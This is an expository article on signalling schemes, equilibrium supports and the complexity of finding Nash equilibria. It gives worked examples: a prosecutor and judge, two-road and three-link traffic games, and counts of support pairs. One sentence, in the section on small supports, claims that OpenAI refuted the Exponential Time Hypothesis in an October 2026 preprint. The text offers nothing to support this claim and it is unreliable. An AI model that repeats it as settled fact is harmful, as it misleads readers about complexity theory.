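# Choosing Equilibrium Supports under Signalling: Why the Search Grows Exponentially and What Is Known to Be Hard

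## Equilibrium supports, beliefs and signals

Information design studies how a person who knows more than the players of a game can change their play by deciding what to tell them. This person, called the principal or sender, observes a fact the players are uncertain about, called the state of the world. A navigation service, for example, learns which roads are blocked this morning, while drivers know only how often blockages occur. An announcement from the service changes what drivers believe, and therefore which roads fill and which empty once traffic settles into an equilibrium. The roads, or more generally the strategies, used in an equilibrium make up its support. The principal can bring about many different beliefs, each with its own equilibrium, and so must choose which supports to aim for.

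In an important class of traffic games, once we know which support each announcement should produce, we can find the best announcement rule by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The hard part is choosing the supports, since even a single player with n strategies has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports.

### Games and the support condition

A finite game consists of some players, a list of strategies for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player may pick one strategy outright or use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random from the list with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy, possibly mixed, such that no player gains by deviating alone. The support of a player's strategy is the set of listed strategies that the player chooses with positive probability. A support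 profile consists of one support for each player.

Take two players, Row and Column, where the entries are what Column pays Row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | 0 |
| **Down** | 1 | 2 |

No pair of definite choices is stable here. From Up and Left, Column would rather move to Right, Row would then move to Down, Column back to Left, and Row back to Up. So both must randomise. If Column plays Left with probability q, Up earns Row 3q on average and Down earns q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. Row has a reason to mix only if these are equal, so q = 1/2 and each strategy earns Row 3/2. Similarly, if Row plays Up with probability p, Column has a reason to mix only if 1 + 2p = 2 − 2p, so p = 1/4.

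The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, and an average equals its largest term only if every term with positive weight is equally large. A strategy profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when it meets the support condition: for each player, all strategies in the support earn the same payoff against the others' play, and no strategy outside the support earns more. In the game above, every player used every strategy, so only the equalities were needed.

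The inequalities matter when the top-left entry falls from 3 to 0. Down now beats Up in both columns, so Row plays Down, Column plays Left, and Column pays Row 1. The inequalities for the unused strategies hold because Up would earn Row 0 and Right would cost Column 2. Now suppose the players are unsure whether the entry is 3 or 0, and both put probability m on 3. If they care about expected payoffs, they treat the entry as 3m. When m is below 1/3, the entry is worth less than 1 and the equilibrium uses only Down and Left. When m is above 1/3, the equilibrium uses all four strategies. The set of beliefs at which the equilibrium has a given support is called a belief region, and this game has two, which meet at m = 1/3.

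### Roads instead of strategies

A traffic network is a set of junctions joined by roads, with a large mass of drivers who travel from origins to destinations. Each driver is too small to affect congestion alone. A road has an affine cost if its travel time at flow x is a·x + b, where a measures how quickly travel time rises with flow and b is the travel time on an empty road. In a Wardrop equilibrium, every used route costs no more than any alternative, which is the support condition with routes in place of strategies. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025) traces the idea to John Glen Wardrop's 1952 work on traffic and credits Beckmann and colleagues (1956) with the proof that such an equilibrium solves a convex optimisation problem. This makes the equilibrium easy to compute. It is also unique when every a is positive.

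*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) gives an example with one unit of traffic and two parallel roads, which carry flows x₁ and x₂. The travel time is x₁ + 2 on the first road and x₂ plus an offset that depends on the state on the second. In one version, the offset is 2.6 when the second road is slow and 1 when it is clear, with equal probability. Drivers who know only these probabilities use the average offset, 1.8. Setting x₁ + 2 = x₂ + 1.8 with x₁ + x₂ = 1 gives flows of 0.4 and 0.6, and every driver expects a travel time of 2.4.

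Suppose instead that all drivers know the second road is clear. They all take it, and each incurs a cost of 2. The first road is empty, yet a driver who switched to it would also incur a cost of 2. Support could therefore mean either the roads with traffic or the active roads. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2022), in *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games*, call a road active when it lies on a lowest-cost route from the origin to the junction where the road ends. They call the set of active roads a support, "somewhat misleadingly", as they admit. In equilibrium, every road with traffic is active, but an active road can be empty, as the first road is here. For traffic games, support will mean the set of active roads in what follows.

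### Signalling schemes as split beliefs

Nature draws the state ω from a finite set according to a publicly known prior μ₀. The principal announces a signalling scheme, which gives the probability π(s | ω) of sending signal s in each state ω. In Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (2017), the principal commits to the scheme before nature draws the state, and the players act after receiving their signals. Without this commitment, the principal could change the scheme after seeing the state, and the signals would be cheap talk. Dughmi defends the assumption by arguing that a principal who plays repeatedly has a reputation to protect, and that an automated service can publish its source code for users to audit.

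On seeing signal s, a player revises the prior by Bayes' rule. The new belief gives state ω the probability

μ_s(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / P(s),

where P(s), the overall chance of the signal, is the sum of π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) over all states. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate the rule with a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor commissions an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and does so with probability 3/7 for an innocent one. The report "guilty" then arrives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 and leaves the judge at a belief of exactly 0.5, while the report "innocent" arrives with probability 0.4 and leaves a belief of 0. The judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, though she knows that 70 per cent of defendants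 are innocent. Full disclosure would have produced 30 per cent.

The two beliefs average back to the prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This always happens, because P(s) μ_s(ω) equals π(s | ω) μ₀(ω), and for each state the probabilities π(s | ω) add up to one over the signals. The converse is more useful. Choose any beliefs μ_s and any weights w_s that average to the prior, and send signals according to

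π(s | ω) = w_s μ_s(ω) / μ₀(ω).

For each state these numbers add up to one because the beliefs average to the prior. Applying Bayes' rule to the numbers gives back the chosen beliefs with the chosen weights. In the trial, 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 gives the 3/7. Economists call the general result the splitting lemma, which *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) credits to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler.

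A signalling scheme thus amounts to a way of writing the prior μ₀ as a weighted average of beliefs, so the principal can choose the beliefs μ_s and weights w_s directly. If f(μ) is the principal's payoff from the equilibrium that follows belief μ, the principal maximises the sum of w_s f(μ_s), or minimises it when f is a travel cost, subject to the weighted average of the beliefs being μ₀.

Probability theorists also use "support" for the set of states to which a belief gives positive probability. Dughmi's survey uses the word in this sense, and Ambrogio and colleagues use it in both senses. Below, "support" alone always refers to strategies or roads, and the other set is called the states that a belief allows.

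### How many signals are enough

With M states, the best scheme needs at most M signals. Without such a limit, splitting would be of little use for computation. To see why the limit holds, suppose a scheme uses more than M signals. Each belief is a list of M numbers, so any M + 1 beliefs are linearly dependent, which means they have a weighted sum equal to zero with coefficients d_s that are not all zero. Since each belief adds up to one, the coefficients add up to zero, so some are positive and some negative. Changing the weights from w_s to w_s + t·d_s therefore leaves the average belief the same, and the principal's payoff changes in proportion to t. We can choose the sign of t so that the payoff does not fall, then increase the size of t until some weight reaches zero and that signal drops out. Repeating this step leaves at most M signals.

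The usual bound on the number of signals comes from Carathéodory's theorem, by which any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. Published bounds differ by one because researchers apply the theorem in different ways. Beliefs over M states have M − 1 free coordinates. Adding the principal's payoff as another coordinate gives M dimensions and hence M + 1 signals, the bound in *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2014) and *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2016). The 2017 survey and Griesbach and colleagues give the tighter bound of M. The difference does not affect the problem's complexity.

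With a single player there is a second bound. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that one signal per action is enough, because each signal can recommend an action. Dughmi points out in a survey that this fails when several players hear the same signal, since they may respond with a mixed equilibrium, which a recommendation of one action to each player does not capture.

### Who hears the signal, and which equilibrium follows

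A public signal reaches every player, so they all hold the same belief afterwards. With private signals, the principal sends each player a separate message, and their beliefs may differ. This difference can matter a lot in the two-road example. If all drivers believe the second road is slow with probability m, both roads are active and the equilibrium cost is 2 + 0.8m. Because this cost is linear in m and m must average 1/2, every public scheme, from silence to full disclosure, gives an average cost of 2.4.

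Private advice does better. The service can recommend the first road to a random 65 per cent of drivers when the second is slow and to 25 per cent when it is clear. A driver sent to the first road infers that the second is slow with probability 0.65/0.9, about 72 per cent, so the expected cost is 2.54 on the first road and 2.62 on the second. For a driver sent to the second road, it is 2.13 there and 2.38 on the first. No driver gains by ignoring the advice, and the average cost falls to 2.315, the least a planner could achieve by assigning routes directly.

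Another complication arises when one belief permits several equilibria. Cheng (2017) uses a small version of a prisoners' dilemma due to Dughmi, in which the state θ is 2, 0 or −2 with equal probability. If both players cooperate, each gets θ − 1, and if both defect, each gets −4. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets θ − 5 and the defector gets 0. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection, whatever the other player does, exactly when the expected value of θ is at least 1. The principal earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 otherwise. If the principal reveals nothing, the expected value is 0 and both players defect. If the principal always reveals the state, they cooperate one time in three. The principal can instead send one signal when θ is 2 or 0 and another when it is −2. The expected value after the first signal is then exactly 1 and the players are indifferent, so cooperation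 is possible two times in three.

When the expectation is exactly 1, cooperation is possible but not certain, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Optimistic selection assumes that players choose the equilibrium that is best for the principal. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the corresponding assumption for their single receiver. Koessler and colleagues call it partial implementation when only some equilibria give the desired outcome, and full implementation when all do. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, in *On Information Design in Games*, also treat the adversarial case, in which the principal must expect the worst equilibrium.

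In the prisoners' dilemma a cautious principal loses very little. If the principal sends the favourable signal in state 0 only nine times out of ten, the expectation rises to about 1.05 and cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, still with a total probability of 63 per cent. In a game with several strictly stable equilibria, there may be no such adjustment, and the value of a scheme can depend on the selection rule. This problem does not arise in zero-sum games (in which one player's gain is the other's loss), because each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, or in traffic games with a unique equilibrium.

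### Words for computational difficulty

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size N, such as N² or N³. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

Hard problems may still allow good approximations. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) gets within any chosen error ε of the best value in time polynomial in N, but the exponent may depend on ε. For example, a PTAS may take time N^(1/ε), which is N¹⁰⁰ for an error of 0.01. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε. Bhaskar and colleagues measure the error as a difference in payoff for zero-sum games and as a ratio of travel costs for road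 networks, and a guarantee of one kind does not necessarily imply the other.

Quasi-polynomial time, which has the form N to a power of log N, lies between polynomial and exponential time. For N = 1000, N³ is a billion, N to the power log₂ N is about 10³⁰, and 2 to the power N has more than 300 digits.

A large number of candidates does not by itself place a problem in any of these classes. Twenty names can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, but a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly without searching through those orderings. Whether the search for supports allows a similar shortcut depends on the game.

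## Finding a Nash equilibrium by trying supports

Finding an equilibrium involves choosing supports even in a single game with known payoffs and no signals. The players' probabilities can take infinitely many values, but there are only finitely many supports, and with two players a linear program can check whether a given pair of supports has an equilibrium. The most direct way to find an equilibrium is therefore to try combinations of supports until one yields an equilibrium.

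### Testing one pair of supports

Let Row have m strategies and Column n, and write a_ij and b_ij for their payoffs when Row plays i and Column plays j. Guess a set I of strategies for Row and a set J for Column, and give every strategy outside these sets probability zero. The guess succeeds if there are probabilities x_i and y_j and payoffs u and v such that

- Σ_j a_ij y_j = u for each i in I, and Σ_j a_ij y_j ≤ u for every other i;
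- Σ_i x_i b_ij = v for each j in J, and Σ_i x_i b_ij ≤ v for every other j;
- the x_i are non-negative and add up to one, and so do the y_j.

These conditions are all linear in the unknowns, so a computer can quickly find a solution or show that none exists. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this system for a game between a defender who places sensors on a network and an intruder who chooses routes through it. They prove that every solution is a Nash equilibrium and that every Nash equilibrium solves the system for its own supports, so a search through all pairs of supports misses no equilibrium. In 1991, Dickhaut and Kaplan published a program that carries out this search.

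Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, works through a small example. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Among the pairs with one strategy per player, only Top and Left pass the test. The next pair to test is Middle and Bottom against both columns. If Column plays Left with probability y₁ and Right with probability y₂, Row is indifferent between Middle and Bottom when 2y₁ + 5y₂ = 6y₂, which gives y₁ = 1/3 and y₂ = 2/3. Middle and Bottom then earn 4 each, and Top would earn only 3. Column is indifferent when Row plays Middle with probability 3/5 and Bottom with probability 2/5. All the conditions hold, so this is a second equilibrium. Testing Top and Middle against both columns gives a third, in which Row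 plays Top and Column plays Left, each with probability 2/3.

Row's support cannot be Top and Bottom when Column mixes Left and Right. Row is indifferent between them only if Column plays Left and Right equally often, but then Top and Bottom each earn 3 while Middle earns 3.5. Making Column indifferent would also require Row to play Top with probability 3/2 and Bottom with probability −1/2, which is impossible.

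### Counting the pairs

Row has 2^m − 1 possible supports and Column has 2^n − 1, so there are (2^m − 1)(2^n − 1) pairs. In most games we can skip the pairs whose supports differ in size. In the example, Row's support cannot contain all three rows, because Top and Middle are equally good only when y₂ = 1/3, and Bottom earns less there.

The general condition is nondegeneracy, which means that no mixed strategy using k pure strategies has more than k pure best replies. In an equilibrium, Row uses only best replies to Column's strategy, so Row's support is no larger than Column's. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that Column's support is no larger than Row's. The two supports therefore have equal size, and such a pair is called balanced.

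We can count the balanced pairs by choosing m of the m + n strategies. The chosen columns form Column's support, and the chosen rows are those that Row leaves out. If we choose k columns, we also choose m − k rows, which leaves k rows for Row's support. Every choice gives a different balanced pair, except the choice of all m rows, which leaves both supports empty. The number of balanced pairs is therefore C(m+n, m) − 1, where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from m + n.

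| Size of game | All support pairs | Balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 2 | 21 | 9 |
| 10 by 10 | 1,046,529 | 184,755 |
| 20 by 20 | 1,099,509,530,625 | 137,846,528,819 |

Testing only balanced pairs reduces the work by a factor of about eight in the 20 by 20 game. An n by n game has about 4ⁿ pairs, of which about 4ⁿ/√(πn) are balanced. At a million pairs per second, testing the balanced pairs would take 38 hours for a 20 by 20 game and more than 3,000 years for a 30 by 30 game. If one player has a fixed number d of strategies and the other has n, however, the number of balanced pairs grows only like n^d, which is polynomial in n.

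Sometimes the list of strategies is itself exponentially long. In the game of Lin and colleagues, a defender who may place a sensor on any of 20 roads has 2²⁰ possible arrangements, about a million, if the budget allows all of them. The defender alone then has about 2 to the power of a million possible supports.

Checking that a game is nondegenerate is also hard, because deciding degeneracy is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed proof of degeneracy in polynomial time. If we want only one equilibrium, trying the balanced pairs is enough, even in a degenerate game. An arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can make any game nondegenerate, and the changed game has an equilibrium with balanced supports. As the change shrinks to zero, some balanced pair recurs infinitely often, and the corresponding equilibria have a limit point that solves the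 linear system for this pair in the original game. Some strategies in I or J may have probability zero in the limit, which the system allows.

### Three or more players

N players with m₁, …, m_N strategies have (2^{m₁} − 1) × … × (2^{m_N} − 1) support profiles. For example, six players with five strategies each have 31⁶ = 887,503,681 profiles.

This number is less alarming relative to the length of the input. With N players who have two strategies each, there are 3^N support profiles, and a full table lists 2^N payoffs for every player. Since 3^N is roughly (2^N)^1.6, the number of profiles is polynomial in the size of the table. It is exponential in the length of the input when the game has a short description, as a traffic network does.

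With three players, the conditions for a fixed support profile are also harder to solve, because a player's expected payoff contains products of the two opponents' probabilities, which makes the conditions polynomial rather than linear. Suppose three firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters earns 1, unless both of the others enter too, in which case it loses 1. A firm that stays out earns 0. If the other two enter with probabilities q and r, entering earns an expected 1 − 2qr, so a firm mixes only if qr = 1/2. When all three firms mix, each pair of probabilities must multiply to 1/2, so every firm enters with probability 1/√2, about 0.71.

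The payoffs are whole numbers but the equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so no algorithm can write it exactly as fractions. This cannot happen in a nondegenerate two-player game with rational payoffs, because its equilibria solve linear equations, which take only ordinary arithmetic. The balance rule also fails with three or more players, because their equilibria can have supports of unequal size even when the payoffs are random.

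### How many equilibria can there be?

We cannot tell from the number of candidates how many of them are equilibria. In the n by n identity game, each player chooses a number from 1 to n, and both get 1 if their numbers match and 0 otherwise. If both players choose uniformly at random from the same non-empty set of numbers, they are in equilibrium, because every number in the set earns the same expected payoff and any other number earns nothing. The game therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for each non-empty set.

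Quint and Shubik conjectured in 1997 that no nondegenerate n by n game has more equilibria than the identity game, which has 2ⁿ − 1. The conjecture is true for n up to 4, and Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel proved it for n = 5 in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024). It is false from n = 6 onwards. In 1999 von Stengel constructed a 6 by 6 game with 75 equilibria, 12 more than the identity game, and larger games in which the number grows roughly like 2.414ⁿ.

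Geometry gives an upper bound on the number of equilibria. A player's mixed strategies, scaled suitably, form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. On each face, either one of the player's own strategies has probability zero or one of the opponent's strategies is a best reply. In a nondegenerate game, every equilibrium strategy is a corner of this polytope, and no two equilibria share a corner. The game therefore has at most as many equilibria as the polytope has corners, and McMullen proved in 1970 the maximum number of corners such a polytope can have. For an n by n game, this bound grows roughly like 2.6ⁿ.

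| Size of game | Equilibria of the identity game | Equilibria in von Stengel's construction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 63 | 75 | 111 |
| 10 by 10 | 1,023 | 2,003 | 4,003 |
| 20 by 20 | 1,048,575 | 9,560,015 | 40,060,019 |

A 20 by 20 game has over 3,000 balanced pairs for every equilibrium that could exist. The program lrsNash takes advantage of this by going through the corners of one polytope, instead of the support pairs, and looking for a matching corner of the other.

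In *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) extend the counts to games in which one player has more strategies than the other. A nondegenerate 3 by n game can have 2n + 1 equilibria when n = 3 or n ≥ 5, but a 3 by 4 game has at most 7. For 4 by 5 games the maximum is 17, below the upper bound of 26 from counting corners. With d rows fixed and n growing, they construct games in which almost every corner belongs to an equilibrium. The number of equilibria then grows like n^(d/2) for even d, compared with n^d support pairs. They conclude that no method for listing all equilibria can be substantially faster than lrsNash on such games. They also warn that these games are unlikely to turn up in practice, because the payoffs seem to need a number of digits proportional to d and rounding them can destroy equilibria.

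Any algorithm that lists all equilibria needs exponential time in the worst case, because some games, such as the identity game, have exponentially many. Finding one equilibrium of the identity game is trivial, since both players can choose the number 1. Listing all equilibria can also take exponential time in rank-1 games, a slight generalisation of zero-sum games in which the two payoff tables sum to a table of products r_i c_j. Von Stengel showed in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012) that these games can have exponentially many equilibria, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find one of them.

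### Following a path

In 1964, Lemke and Howson found a way to reach an equilibrium without listing supports. In an equilibrium, every strategy of either player is unused or a best reply. The algorithm starts at an artificial point that also meets this requirement, because all probabilities are zero and every strategy counts as unused. It then drops the requirement for one chosen strategy and moves from corner to corner along the edges of the two polytopes, keeping the requirement for all the others. At each corner on the way, exactly one strategy is both unused and a best reply, and giving up one of these properties determines the next edge. In a nondegenerate game the path cannot branch or return to an earlier corner, so it ends at a point where the requirement holds for every strategy again, which is an equilibrium.

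Each step is easy, but the path can be very long. *Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2015) constructs games with m rows and 3m columns in which the path length grows exponentially in m, at a rate between about 1.25^m and 1.55^m depending on which strategy the algorithm drops.

These games defeat support enumeration too. They have 3^(m/2) equilibria, all of which use every row and exactly m of the 3m columns. Even an algorithm that knows the sizes must look for the right columns among C(3m, m) sets. If it tries these sets in random order, it needs on average

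(C(3m, m) − E)/(E + 1) + 1

attempts, where E is the number of equilibria. For m = 10 this is about 123,000 attempts, in spite of the 243 equilibria, and for m = 20 it is about 71 billion.

### Any equilibrium or a good one

The examples so far show that particular algorithms can be slow, but some other method might always be fast. The known complexity results differ depending on whether we accept any equilibrium or require one with a certain property.

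Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game belongs to a class of problems called PPAD, as the Lemke-Howson paths show. PPAD contains the problems that we can translate into the following one. A short program describes an enormous collection of one-way lines by giving the next and previous point of any point. We know where one line begins and must find another end, which can be the end of that line or either end of a different one. Such an end must exist, but following the line may take exponentially many steps. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four players, and Chen and Deng proved it for two. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD, including the computation of approximate fixed points of continuous functions. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. Collevecchio,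 Lugosi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, note that the problem stays PPAD-complete when every payoff is 0 or 1.

PPAD-completeness is different from NP-hardness. NP-complete problems are yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

Once we require an equilibrium to have a particular property, one may not exist, and deciding whether one does can be NP-hard. A short construction shows how. Suppose a network has points on a left side and a right side, with some links between the sides. Deciding whether there are k points on each side with all k² links between them present is NP-complete. In the corresponding game, Row chooses a left point and Column a right point, and each player gets 1 if a link joins the two points and 0 if not. Either player may instead bet on the other's point, which wins k from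 the other player if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. If both bet, both get 0.

The payoffs add up to 2 when the players choose linked points and to 0 otherwise. In an equilibrium with a total payoff of 2, every point one player uses is therefore linked to every point the other uses, and each player earns 1. A bet on a point that the opponent plays with probability p earns kp, so no point can have a probability above 1/k, and each player must use at least k points. The answer to the original question is then yes. Conversely, if the k points on each side exist, both players choosing evenly among them is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 2. An algorithm that decides whether the game has an equilibrium with total payoff 2 therefore solves an NP-complete problem. The game always has some equilibrium, but its total payoff may be lower.

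Gilboa and Zemel published the first results of this kind in 1989. According to *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021), the NP-complete questions include whether a game has more than one equilibrium, one with at least a given payoff, or one that uses or avoids a given strategy. Conitzer and Sandholm later derived many such results from a single construction. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) covers questions about support size, such as whether there is an equilibrium in which every player uses at least k strategies, or at most k. These remain hard even when all payoffs are 0 or 1 and the players have the same options.

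Finding an equilibrium with index +1 is a case between the two tasks. In a nondegenerate game every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the two ends of a Lemke-Howson path always have opposite signs. Equilibria with index +1 are more robust in several senses; for example, an equilibrium must have this index to be stable under many models of how players adjust over time. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, prove that finding one is complete for the class PPADS, in which the answer must be the final point of a line and another starting point does not count. PPADS contains PPAD, and nobody knows whether it is larger.

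These results matter for a principal who wants a high total payoff. Under optimistic selection, computing a scheme's value can require solving an NP-hard problem, even when there is only one possible state and so nothing to signal.

### When the supports are small

If we know that some equilibrium uses at most k strategies per player, there are on the order of n^(2k) pairs of supports to test. This is polynomial for fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. With 1,000 strategies each, there are about 2.5 × 10¹¹ pairs of size two and about 7 × 10²⁵ of size five. An algorithm would scale far better if k affected only a constant factor in its running time, as in 2^k n³. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Estivill-Castro and Parsa proved in 2009 that deciding whether an equilibrium with supports of size at most k exists is W[2]-hard, which is strong evidence that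 no such algorithm exists for general games.

Special structure in a game can shorten the search. *Parameterized Two-Player Nash Equilibrium* (2010) gives an algorithm for games in which Row has only k strategies and only ℓ different payoffs, while Column may have any number of strategies. Columns that give Row the same payoffs are of the same type, so there are at most ℓ^k types. Column needs at most one column of each type, because columns of the same type are interchangeable to Row. Some equilibrium also uses at most k + 1 columns. The algorithm therefore needs at most ℓ^(O(k²)) guesses, however many columns there are.

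Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* that approximate equilibria with supports of logarithmic size always exist, which gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Some arguments that such algorithms cannot be much faster relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in an October 2026 preprint cited in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026).

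Exact equilibria with small supports are common in practice, and Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005) use this fact in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*. For two players, their algorithm tests balanced pairs of supports first, starting with the smallest. It fixes Row's support before Column's, then discards any column that is worse than some other column against every row in Row's support, because such a column cannot be part of the equilibrium. The algorithm does this before solving any linear programs.

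They compared support enumeration with Lemke-Howson on games with 300 strategies per player, using 100 games from each of 24 families. Support enumeration had the shorter median time in every family for which they reported results. On games with independent, uniformly random payoffs, it solved every instance up to 1,000 strategies within half an hour, while Lemke-Howson solved none with more than 600. Faster software for the linear programs accounted for part of the advantage, but they judged this part much too small to explain the gap. A larger part came from the test games. Many had an equilibrium in which each player uses a single strategy, and with 300 strategies per player there are only 90,000 such pairs to check.

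The difficult games were those in which one player's gain tends to be the other's loss. When the correlation between the two payoffs was −0.9, neither algorithm solved any game. These games have fewer equilibria, and the equilibrium supports tend to contain about half of each player's strategies, the size at which there are the most candidates. With 300 strategies per player, there are about 10¹⁷⁸ pairs of supports with 150 strategies each. At a correlation of exactly −1, however, the game is zero-sum, and a single linear program finds an equilibrium without searching through supports.

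Starting with small supports can also be the worst order. Savani and von Stengel consider games in which Row wins by matching Column's number and Column wins by choosing the number that follows Row's on a fixed circular list. If the list contains all n numbers, the only equilibrium uses every strategy. A search that starts with small supports would try all the other balanced pairs first, 137,846,528,818 of them when n = 20. Lemke-Howson solves the same game in the fewest steps possible.

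### Random payoffs and random noise

The small supports have a mathematical explanation. In a large two-player game with independent payoffs from a continuous distribution, the number of equilibria with one strategy per player approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so at least one exists about 63 per cent of the time. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) showed that for normal or uniform payoffs, an equilibrium with two strategies per player exists with probability 1 − O(1/log n). Support enumeration then succeeds in about n³ steps. McLennan and Berg (2005) showed that the expected number of equilibria in random games is exponential, so here again one equilibrium is easy to find even though there are many.

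A high probability of success does not guarantee a short average running time. If the search among small supports fails, we can fall back on Lemke-Howson, but its best general bound is about 2.598ⁿ steps. Even if the search fails with probability only 1/log n, the resulting bound on the average time is still exponential. For that bound to be polynomial, failures must be exponentially rare.

Collevecchio and colleagues achieve this for nearly all random win-lose games, in which each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm looks for an equilibrium in which each player uses one strategy, then for one with supports of a chosen size ℓ, and runs Lemke-Howson if both searches fail. If p is at least 0.977/√n, the first search almost always succeeds. Any cell in which both players get 1 is an equilibrium, and the probability that no such cell exists is at most e^(−p²n²) ≤ 2.598^(−n).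 Lemke-Howson is therefore needed so rarely that it adds only a constant number of steps on average. The first search also almost always succeeds if p is at most 0.3849/n. With all but exponentially small probability, some row gives Column 0 throughout and some column gives Row 0 throughout. The cell where they cross is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

For values of p in between, the proof uses a network with one point per strategy and an arrow from each strategy to every opposing strategy that beats it. A cycle through ℓ rows and ℓ columns gives an equilibrium if no outside strategy beats two or more members of the cycle. In the simplest case, where no other arrows connect members of the cycle, each player chooses evenly among the ℓ strategies and wins with probability 1/ℓ, and an outside strategy wins at most as often. Such cycles are missing so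 rarely that the average running time stays polynomial, except in two narrow ranges near 1/n and 1/√n, which remain open. The proof does not cover normal or uniform payoffs.

Real games are neither random nor designed to be difficult, so smoothed analysis combines the two cases. An adversary chooses the game, we add a little random noise to it, and we measure the average running time. This approach explained why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice although it takes exponential time in the worst case. But Attias, Dagan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*, recall that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game stays PPAD-hard when the noise in each payoff shrinks polynomially with n. Under randomised reductions, which may use coin flips, the problem stays hard even with noise of constant size.

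Noise does reduce the exponent. For a fixed number of players, the algorithm of Attias and colleagues guesses the supports, then narrows down the probabilities on finer and finer grids. It finds an equilibrium within error ε after an average of 2^(O(n)) · log(1/ε) payoff evaluations, whereas solving the polynomial equations directly can take n^(O(n)) · log(1/ε) steps in the worst case.

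## How a change of belief changes which roads are used

The traffic games of Griesbach and colleagues have a unique equilibrium, which a computer can find without searching through possible supports. Each belief therefore determines a single support, and we can ask how the support changes as the belief changes.

In the 2022 model of Griesbach and colleagues, the travel time on road e is a_e·x + b_e^θ when the road carries flow x in state θ. The state changes only the offset b_e^θ, so an accident, for example, adds a fixed delay but does not alter how steeply travel time rises with traffic. Drivers who hold the belief μ expect a travel time of a_e·x + b̄_e, where b̄_e is the average of the offsets b_e^θ weighted by the probabilities μ_θ.

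### Three links between two points

One unit of traffic travels from s to t over three parallel links. There are two states, and m is the probability that drivers assign to state 2.

| Link | Cost in state 1 | Cost in state 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2x | 2x + 4 | 2x + 4m |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Upper | 2x + 5 | 2x | 2x + 5 − 5m |

When m is 0, all drivers take the lower link at a cost of 2. This cost rises with m and reaches 3 at m = 1/4, with everyone still on the link. As m grows further, enough drivers move to the middle link to keep the cost of the lower link at 3. At m = 2/5 the offset of the upper link has fallen to 3, so drivers begin to use that link too. At m = 3/4 the offset of the lower link reaches 3 and its last drivers leave. At m = 4/5 the upper link can carry everyone at a cost of 3, which empties the middle link.

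| m | Lower flow | Middle flow | Upper flow | Cost per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 + 4m |
| 1/4 to 2/5 | (3 − 4m)/2 | (4m − 1)/2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2/5 to 3/4 | (3 − 4m)/2 | (1 − m)/2 | (5m − 2)/2 | 3 |
| 3/4 to 4/5 | 0 | (4 − 5m)/2 | (5m − 2)/2 | 3 |
| 4/5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 − 5m |

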